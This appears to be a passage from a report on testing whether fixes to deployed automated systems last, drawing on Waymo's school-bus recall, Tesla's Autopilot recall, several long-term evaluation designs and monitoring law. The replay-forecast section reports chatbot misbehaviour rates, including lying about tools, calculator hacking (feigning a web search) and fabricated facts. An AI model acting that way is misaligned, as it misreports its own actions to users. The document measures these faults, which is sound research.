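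On 24 November, a week after Waymo had finished the update, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the report, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The recall was for the same fix as the November update, so the filing did not change the software, and no car had to go to a workshop. In January, Austin's school district complained of violations after both the update and the recall, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

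### Violations in Austin during and after the rollout

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one of those five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

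The district concluded that the updates weren't working. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the remedy than they appear, because the rollout began on 5 November and took 13 days. A car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have been running the old software. The dates do suggest that Waymo gave its assurance too early. Judging the remedy itself would require matching each violation to the software the car was running, and NHTSA asked Waymo for this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December.

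Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the update, though the update may have made such violations less common. A district spokesperson, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, reported a 20th citation as of 1 December. By mid-January, cameras on the buses had recorded 24 violations according to School Transportation News, or 23 according to Education Week (2026).

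The numbers are too small to show whether the violation rate really fell. Using the higher total, the district recorded five violations in the eight weeks after its letter. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week, the expected number would be 12, and if violations occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 2%. But schools close for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If three of those eight weeks had no school, the expected number falls to 7.5 and the chance of five or fewer rises to 24%, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

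Some of the violations may have been unrelated to the defect covered by the recall. Waymo linked 12 citations dated from 25 September to 14 November to that defect, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. At least seven therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not linked them to the defect.

The incident that first drew NHTSA's attention may have had another cause. On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, as ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reported. If that is right, a better rule for responding to active signals would not have helped, because the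 car had not detected any.

In its December letter, NHTSA defined the behaviour under investigation much more broadly than Waymo defined the defect. NHTSA's definition covered passing, for any reason, a school bus that was loading or unloading, preparing to do so, or just finishing. A remedy can therefore fully correct the defect in the recall report and still leave many violations that the regulator and the district care about.

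### The remote worker's answer on 12 January

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

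The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise its cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

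The remedy, as Waymo described it, could hardly have prevented this. It covers how a car responds to a bus with active signals, and the worker had just told the car that the signals were not active. Until then, the car had done what the remedy was meant to make it do. The old concern about blocking other vehicles may have prompted the car's query to the worker, but the preliminary account contains no evidence of this, and the investigators have not yet determined the cause.

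A different software change could have helped, such as programming the car to wait for the stop arms to fold whatever the worker answers, or to ask a second worker when the first answer conflicts with what the car's cameras detect. Both options have drawbacks. Waymo presumably lets workers answer such questions because the car is sometimes wrong, and a car that ignored their answers could sit for an hour behind a parked bus with a faulty stop arm.

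The remote worker is like the harness around a language model, since a developer can correct the driving software and leave a fault in the service around it. NHTSA had anticipated this nearly six weeks before the incident, when it defined Waymo's driving system to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to its operation, and asked when a remote worker may let a car proceed past a stopped bus. Remote workers could probably have given a wrong answer before November too. If so, the fault was discovered late, and the remedy did not become less effective over time.

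### Query RQ26006 and the incidents after the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, but it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. NHTSA wrote in the filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, that it opened the query because "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the remedy date. It will also investigate what caused those later incidents.

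NHTSA has not published its total count of Waymo school-bus incidents. It marked the count as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing. News reports gave 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure is the school district's count from November 2025 and excludes later violations.

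At least 14 of Austin's violations happened before 5 November 2025. If NHTSA included all of these, it must know of at least 15 incidents after the remedy for the later incidents to be a majority. Austin's own tally had risen by only about five by mid-January, so the rest would have to come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

A majority after the remedy can still be compatible with a large improvement. The cars ran the defective release widely for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025. Nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query. Suppose the cars met k times as many stopped school buses after the remedy as before it, and that NHTSA learned of the same share of incidents in both periods. Most incidents will then fall in the later period whenever

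(rate after) / (rate before) > 1/k

With k = 4, most of the incidents would still fall in the later period if the remedy cut the rate of illegal passing by 70%, but not if it cut the rate by 80%. NHTSA's statement is therefore evidence against a nearly complete fix, but the strength of that evidence depends on k, which nobody has published.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If true, this is good evidence of improvement. At Austin's earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about 30 in the perhaps 20 weeks of school from April to early November. By the 3/n bound, none in 20 weeks implies a rate of at most 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate.

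That calculation holds only if the authorities looked for violations and issued tickets as they did in 2025, and if Waymo drove as much near school buses. A violation also leads to a citation only if somebody records the car, reviews the video and issues the ticket. The Austin district could confirm or contradict Waymo's claim for its own buses but not for those in other cities.

Even if illegal passing did stop in March, the November remedy may not be the reason. Waymo keeps updating its software and can also retrain its remote staff, so a clean record since March would be evidence about the system as it was in the spring and autumn of 2026. Violations in December and January are evidence about the remedy that Waymo recorded in the recall. Waymo told reporters that it supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's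 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This is reasonable, since a robotaxi's software changes after a recall and a replacement brake hose does not. These changes also make it more important to record which software version was in use at each incident.

### Counting encounters as well as incidents

To judge the remedy fairly, we need the number of illegal passes divided by the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. The invented figures below show how badly a count of illegal passes alone can mislead.

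| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 30 |
| Encounters with stopped buses per week | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total encounters | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Chance of an illegal pass at each encounter | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Illegal passes | 18 | 30 |
| Share of buses with cameras | 50% | 100% |
| Recorded passes | 9 | 30 |

In this example the remedy cuts the risk at each encounter by two-thirds, but the number of recorded passes more than triples. Of those passes, 77% come after the remedy. Conversely, a summer holiday, a smaller fleet or broken cameras could make a useless remedy look successful.

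In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing figure, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo should be able to estimate this from its cars' records. Miles driven would be a poor substitute, because a car may encounter several school buses in ten miles around Austin at 7:30 on a weekday but none in a thousand miles on a motorway at midnight.

Fleet size is also only a rough guide. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A separate recall the following spring, described in *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), covered 3,791, including a newer generation of cars. The 2,895 cars in the November query are about three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to EcoloAuto. So the fleet grew during the year, but slightly fewer cars are under investigation than were in the original recall. None of these totals shows how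 many cars were in Austin during school hours. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). With five times as many cars in similar use, incidents would increase about fivefold even if each car became no more dangerous.

The number of recorded violations depends partly on how many buses have cameras. A city whose buses have none may record no violations, even if cars pass the buses illegally. Waymo's own records may also be incomplete, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus may not log the encounter. If the two sets of records are independent, comparing them can help estimate the true total. Suppose that, for a group of buses with cameras, Waymo's logs contain 12 illegal passes, the cameras recorded 15, and nine appear in both. The cameras caught nine of Waymo's 12, or 75%, so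 if they caught the same share of all passes, the true total is about 15 / 0.75 = 20. This estimate will be too low if the passes the cars tend to miss are also ones the cameras tend to miss.

A count of encounters would also allow a check of a claim by Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer. He said the company believed that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The claim is plausible. Waymo had reviewed figures on human violations before deciding on the recall, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. But the comparison needs a violation rate for each group, preferably from the same cameras on the same routes. Doing better than human drivers would also fall well short of the district's demand for a guarantee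 that the cars would obey the law.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall and the driver's part in it

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with the regulator, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent such misuse. Tesla's fix had to change what drivers did, which is harder to test than a change in what the car does, like the one Waymo needed.

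The remedy was another software update. It enlarged the alerts telling drivers to pay attention and, in two models, moved them closer to the driver's line of sight, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts. The update also let drivers switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the drive stalk, but this was not the default on cars already on the road, according to IoT World Today's *tesla autopilot probe intensifies 20 more crashes since last recall fix*.

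On 25 April 2024, less than five months later, NHTSA opened query RQ24009. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives three main grounds for concern. First, crashes had occurred since the remedy, and the filing lists 20 of them. Second, NHTSA's preliminary tests of updated cars had raised doubts. Third, Tesla had acknowledged that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left out of the recall some later updates that seemed to address the same problems.

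The 20 crashes are hard to interpret for the same reason as the school-bus incidents. That number in four months could be high or low for a fleet of two million cars, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on and how often such crashes had happened before. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage since the update and the numbers of warnings and suspensions. Even an accurate crash rate per mile of Autopilot could miss part of the remedy's effect, because suspensions could prevent crashes by making careless drivers use Autopilot less, without making the remaining miles any safer.

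NHTSA's own tests avoid the problem of exposure. Its investigators compared the warnings before and after the update and were "unable to identify a difference" in when the sequence of warnings began, as PropertyCasualty360 quotes them. Such a comparison needs only a few cars, can be done within days of a release, and measures something the remedy was supposed to improve. The result is stronger evidence against the remedy than the crash count. It doesn't show whether drivers respond better to a larger alert that starts at the same moment, or pay more attention because they don't want to lose Autopilot for a week. Drivers may also get used to the larger alerts, which a test in the first days could not detect.

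The Associated Press (2024) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla how it had used research on human behaviour when testing the remedy, and that the agency planned to examine whether the warnings were adequate when the driver-monitoring camera was covered. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of attempting "the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. That was his interpretation of NHTSA's letter, in which the agency raised concerns and asked for evidence but did not reach a conclusion.

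Tesla's first reply, in July 2024, was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In August NHTSA gave Tesla more time to send some attachments. There appears to be no public document closing the query or showing whether NHTSA found the remedy adequate.

### Updated cars and changed behaviour

NHTSA has regularly published the number of recalled cars that Tesla has either remedied or inspected and found to need no remedy. In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), this total rises from 1,821,966 in May 2024, or 90% of the recalled cars, to 2,007,492 in January 2026, or 99%. The figures track delivery of the remedy, which is necessary for it to work, but they are no evidence that drivers pay more attention.

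Part of the remedy was optional, so the update could reach almost every car and still prevent only a small share of crashes. Suppose that 99% of cars receive an update, 30% of their owners turn on an optional safeguard, and the safeguard prevents half of the relevant crashes in cars that use it. If those owners are typical drivers, the safeguard prevents 0.99 × 0.30 × 0.5, or about 15%, of the relevant crashes. Raising delivery from 90% to 99% accounts for just over one percentage point of that. If the drivers who turn it on are mostly the careful ones, the safeguard prevents fewer crashes.

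Waymo owns its cars, so it could install the remedy in all of them within 13 days without having to ask anyone to switch it on. This was the right way to treat a known danger to children, but it left no cars on the old software for comparison. Tesla still had about 24,000 cars to update in January 2026, but they would make a poor comparison group because a car that has gone two years without an update may be in storage or rarely driven.

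## Evaluation designs that show whether a fix lasts

Developers have several ways to keep the kind of comparison that Waymo's fleet-wide update ruled out, or to find a substitute for it. Each covers a different length of time and misses different faults.

### Holdbacks, soak periods and gradual rollout

To run a holdback, the developer picks a small share of users at random, perhaps 5%, and keeps them on the old version when everyone else gets the new one. The developer then compares the two groups every week for several months. This comparison can show whether the fix is wearing off or people are asking different things. The figures below are invented.

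| | Fault rate, updated users | Fault rate, holdback | Failures the fix prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1% | 4% | 75% |
| Week 12, if the fix has decayed | 3% | 4% | 25% |
| Week 12, if users' questions have changed | 3% | 12% | 75% |

The fault rate among updated users could triple because the fix has lost most of its effect, or because users now ask questions that provoke the fault more often, even though the fix works as well as ever. A developer who tracked only the updated users couldn't tell which had happened. Comparing them with the holdback, the users who didn't receive the fix, distinguishes the two cases.

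An ordinary A/B test usually ends too soon to show either pattern. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines the short-run effect as the effect after seven days, or after the typical length of a platform's experiments.

With a holdback, the developer has to keep a second version running. Some users also don't get the fix, so a holdback can't be used for a dangerous fault like the school-bus one. It suits changes where the old version is safer, such as a new personality or a cheaper default setting.

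The groups also have to stay alike in everything except the fix. If the developer gives ten later updates only to the users who have the fix, the difference between the groups in month six reflects all eleven changes. Both groups can easily share later updates when the fix is a line in a system prompt. When the fix is a round of training, the developer has to train two models for each later update, so it may not be able to afford the holdback beyond the next model.

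People who dislike a version may leave, and those who remain will look content. The developer should therefore count everyone assigned to a group, including those who have stopped using the product. A small holdback group is also slow to show whether a fix has reduced rare faults. If the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and the holdback group uses it 50,000 times a week, there will be about five failures a week, too few to show quickly that the fix has halved the rate.

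In a soak period, a change runs in limited use for a set time, and the developer releases it fully only if nothing goes wrong. The main drawback is delay, and waiting alone isn't enough to find problems. For example, a week's soak would have exposed the Claude Code caching bug only if the users had included people who return to old sessions and somebody had looked at those sessions separately.

In a gradual rollout, the developer moves users to the new version in steps, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and applies a stopping rule at each step. Suppose a system handles a million uses a day and the new version has a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. At the 1% step, the fault appears about once a day, so the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it within three days. About three uses will have failed by then, compared with 300 after three days of full release.

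Gradual rollout takes few resources and limits the damage from a failure discovered late, provided somebody recognises it as a failure. It is less useful for detecting whether a fix decays, because no comparison group remains after the last step. If the first users are volunteers or all live in one region, they may differ from everyone else in ways that affect the result.

### Giving both groups the same version again

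A holdback compares two versions while people are using them, so it cannot separate a version's current effects from changes it has already caused in its users. For example, people who have used a flattering chatbot for two months may check its answers less carefully, and may keep doing so after the developer removes the flattery.

Google faced a similar problem with advertising. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, point out that the effect measured during an experiment does not always predict the effect once users have changed their behaviour in response. The post-period design measures this change in behaviour directly:

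1. Split users at random and check that the groups behave alike while they have the same version.
2. Give the groups different versions for several weeks or months.
3. Give both groups the same version again and compare their behaviour.

In the last step both groups see the same thing, so any remaining difference is a lasting effect of what they saw before. The Google team looked for "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", lasting changes in how readily people interact with the ads on a results page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) suggests that much of the method would also work for other habits, such as how often people visit a website or use a feature.

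Suppose Google shows one group of users more ads than another, and this raises revenue by 4% at first. When both groups go back to seeing the same ads, the group that had seen more clicks 6% less often. If Google kept the extra ads permanently, revenue would be 1.04 × 0.94, or about 0.98 times its old level, so the initial 4% gain would become a 2% loss.

The real result followed the same pattern, according to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post named after the Google paper. Showing more ads brought in more money at first, but the extra ads were of lower quality. Over time, people looked at and clicked on ads less and were less likely to come back. Showing fewer ads therefore earned less in the short term but more in the long term, and Google cut advertising on mobile devices by half. The post does not give the size of the long-term gain.

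A chatbot developer could use this design to find out whether an agreeable version had made people more dependent on it. Two groups would use different versions for two months, then both would switch to the same version, and the developer would compare how often each group questioned a wrong answer. If the chatbot has memory, any difference may come from its stored notes rather than the users, so the developer could switch memory off for both groups during the comparison.

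The design measures consequences for the user, which few other tests do. It takes months and exposes one group to a version that may be bad for them. The effect may also start to fade as soon as the last step begins, so a late measurement will underestimate it. Because both groups end on the same version, the comparison can't show whether a fix to the model has decayed.

### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

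Evaluators sometimes can't wait for the outcome that matters, such as whether someone is still in work nine years after a training course. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) proposes a way to estimate the effect on that outcome from early measures. It requires past data that include both the early measures and the late outcome.

1. Use the past data to learn how the early measures, together with facts about each person from before the treatment, predict the late outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
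2. Run a new experiment just long enough to collect the early measures.
3. Calculate the index for each person in the experiment and compare the averages of the two groups.

If S stands for the early measures, X for the earlier facts and Y for the late outcome, the index is

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

which means the average late outcome among people with those values of S and X. The estimated effect of a new version is the average of μ among people who received it minus the average among people who did not.

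Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. An early estimate can be more precise because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the treatment.

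*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar check in business, where the researchers waited 18 months to measure actual revenue. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the 18-month figures. The researchers also tested rules that chose which customers to treat directly from the first one to six months of revenue, without an index. These rules did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. The early data were useful only after the researchers had learned how those data related to the late outcome.

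An invented example shows how an index can reverse the verdict of a popular early measure. A developer wants to know whether people will still be using an assistant after a year. Records from earlier releases give this rule, with all quantities as fractions:

share still using it = 0.30 + 0.2 × (thumbs-up rate) − 1.0 × (share of answers the user later corrects)

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
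| Thumbs-up rate in the first week | 70% | 80% |
| Answers the user later corrects | 10% | 16% |
| Predicted share still using it after a year | 34% | 30% |

The thumbs-up rate rises by ten points, which adds two points to the prediction, but the extra corrections subtract six, for a net drop of four. A developer who looked only at the thumbs-up rate would release the new version and lose users.

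*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the prediction depends on. The first, *unconfoundedness*, is that the groups in the experiment are comparable once the researchers allow for X. Random assignment satisfies this assumption. The second, *surrogacy*, is that once we know the early measures, knowing the treatment adds no information about the late outcome. The third, *comparability*, is that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the past data and in the new experiment.

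The surrogacy assumption fails if the new version affects people in ways the early measures don't capture. If the developer in the example had recorded only the thumbs-up rate, the index would have predicted a gain. Adding more early measures makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Comparability is a particular worry for AI systems because training can change what a rating means, as it did in the shopping experiments. An index learned from customers of the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings would have poorly predicted outcomes for customers of the other chatbot.

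The index can also be wrong when an unobserved cause affects both the early measure and the late outcome, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) considers. Keen users, for instance, may have longer conversations and also keep their subscriptions for longer. Past data would then make it look as if long conversations lead people to stay, and the index would be higher for a version that merely drags conversations out. The paper warns that this can cause a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises and long-term retention falls.

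*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives an example from search engines. If the results get worse, people have to search more, so the number of queries goes up at first, but more people eventually give up on the engine.

Developers can test an index before they rely on it by leaving one past release out of the data, predicting its late outcome and comparing the prediction with what happened. This requires a good number of past releases, and a company whose product changes completely every year may not have enough relevant ones. Some companies use a much cruder version, which *Evaluating for the long term* calls an "autosurrogate". They use the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure. Unless the factor is negative, the estimate has the same sign as the early result, so it would have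 missed the loss in the example.

### Replaying real conversations on a new model

A developer can also test a new model on yesterday's conversations. OpenAI described an early form of this as "production evaluations" in December 2025. Williams and colleagues later turned it into a forecast that OpenAI could check:

1. Take a uniform sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
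2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with fixed grading instructions, and record the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real replies and compare.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly and measured the real rates between 7 and 21 days after release. They revised the forecasts using a more realistic replay after release, but before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

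| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful, but the last was badly wrong. Lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a replay would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that the fault would nearly vanish, but it became three times as common. A developer who had used the replay to confirm a fix would have wrongly reported that the fix worked.

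Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that only the environment differed from the real product. From this they traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly. They have since corrected one of the differences.

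Across three releases and 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible guess would also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Assuming that rates will stay the same gives a harder comparison. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the developer learns which categories those are only after release.

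The study also shows why someone who can correct forecasts needs to check them. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. Once they corrected it, the replay outperformed those prompts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8.

The most useful comparison for a fix may come months after release, when the developer can replay the current month's conversations on both the saved release-day model and the current one. If both models show the fault more often than at release, users' requests have probably changed. If only the current model does, the fix has probably decayed. This comparison requires the old model, matching tools and the same graders, which takes resources, but far fewer than retraining.

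Replay tests only the next reply, in conversations that another model shaped, so it can't detect harm that builds up over weeks of contact. It also misses problems that don't appear in the sampled conversations. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts provide little information about those.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools act on the outside world. An untested model that sends real messages or deletes real files could cause the harm the test is meant to catch. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses in internal coding sessions. At first, when another model was asked which record was real, it picked the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could draw on the original session, the matching code and past tool responses, the figure rose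 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outside researchers can't access private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI cautions that conversations people chose to share may not represent more sensitive uses. Researchers could use WildChat to detect a large change in a model but not to confirm a modest fix.

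### Repeating the test and charting slow trends

When developers rerun a fix's original test after a later update, they should compare the score with the one from the day the fix was released, as well as with the previous version's. If they compare only with the previous version and accept any drop of up to one point, ten updates can lower the score from 95% to 85% without failing a check.

The test needs to suit the fix. A test of retraining should include prompts that resemble the bad training data. Staff should test an edited fact after a round of fine-tuning on unrelated material, and they can test a system prompt by removing lines one at a time.

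Rerunning a test is easy, but the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's rates because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the originals. Developers who keep the old outputs can also regrade them, but with only the old scores they couldn't tell a better model from a more lenient grader. Developers may also come to favour updates that pass a familiar test, so they need to add new questions and keep some hidden from the people who train the model.

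Between updates, small changes in real use can add up without any one week looking unusual. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of them:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the measurement in week t, such as the number of failures in 1,000 audited replies, and k is an allowance slightly above the normal level. A measurement above k raises the total S and one below k lowers it, but never below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later decline. The developer investigates when S reaches a limit chosen in advance.

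Suppose a system normally fails 10 times per 1,000 replies after a fix, and the developer wants to notice a rise to 14. A common choice for k is 12, halfway between the two rates. The limit in this example is 10.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, x(t) | 10 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Running total, S(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

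The chart triggers an alarm in week 9. An alarm based on any single week with 20 or more failures, about three standard deviations above normal, would never have gone off.

If failures are independent and the true rate stays at 10, this chart gives a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate rises to 14, the chart takes five or six weeks on average to signal the increase. Lowering the limit would shorten that delay but cause more false alarms.

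Real rates are less steady than this. Misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied considerably while a single model was in service, so a developer should set k and the limit based on the variation observed over several months. The chart tracks only the faults that someone is counting, and it doesn't show why a rate rose. A new group of users, a change in the grader or a fix that has weakened can all produce the same curve. Replaying the release-day model is one way to tell these causes apart.

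### Legal duties to keep monitoring

Developers have mostly been free to choose whether to use these designs. In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act now requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain products. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. According to Agent Liability EU's guide, *EU AI Act · Article 72*, the results must feed back into how the provider manages risk.

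The monitoring must follow a plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

The same amendment postponed much of the law on high-risk systems, which makes the dates awkward.

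| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| General application of the Act, including Article 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Guidance on the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Classification, requirements and providers' duties for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment keeps the general application date for provisions without their own date, and Article 72 has none. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* accordingly lists monitoring as required since 2 August 2026 for some product-related systems.

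It is unclear what this duty requires for now. The rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply, nor do the requirements a provider is supposed to monitor. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to measure compliance against until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act generally covers systems that were on the market before the later dates only once their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could discourage some fixes, because a provider that makes a major repair to an old system may bring it under all the rules, including monitoring, and might avoid this by leaving the fault alone.

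Article 72 does not require providers to prove that a particular fix worked, whether through a holdback, a comparison with the old version or a minimum period of observation after a change. A provider with good data might notice that a fault had returned, but it could also satisfy the article with a falling error rate unrelated to the fix. The article would not cover many of the systems in the earlier cases. General-purpose chatbots and coding assistants are not high-risk merely because many people use them, and cars come under separate vehicle law.

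*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the main US federal document on the subject, imposes no equivalent duty. It was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical guidance, and draws on 87 papers and three workshops. Workshop participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

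Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. A failed fix could show up in any of these, but none is specifically about checking past fixes. Human interaction, the category that would include sycophancy, came up more in the workshops than in the literature, which they take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected this category.

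The document mostly lists what is missing. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and uncertainty about what to measure. How often to monitor is also an open question. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring detects an anomaly. NIST does not ask developers to show that a fix worked, and it sets no threshold or deadline for finding out.
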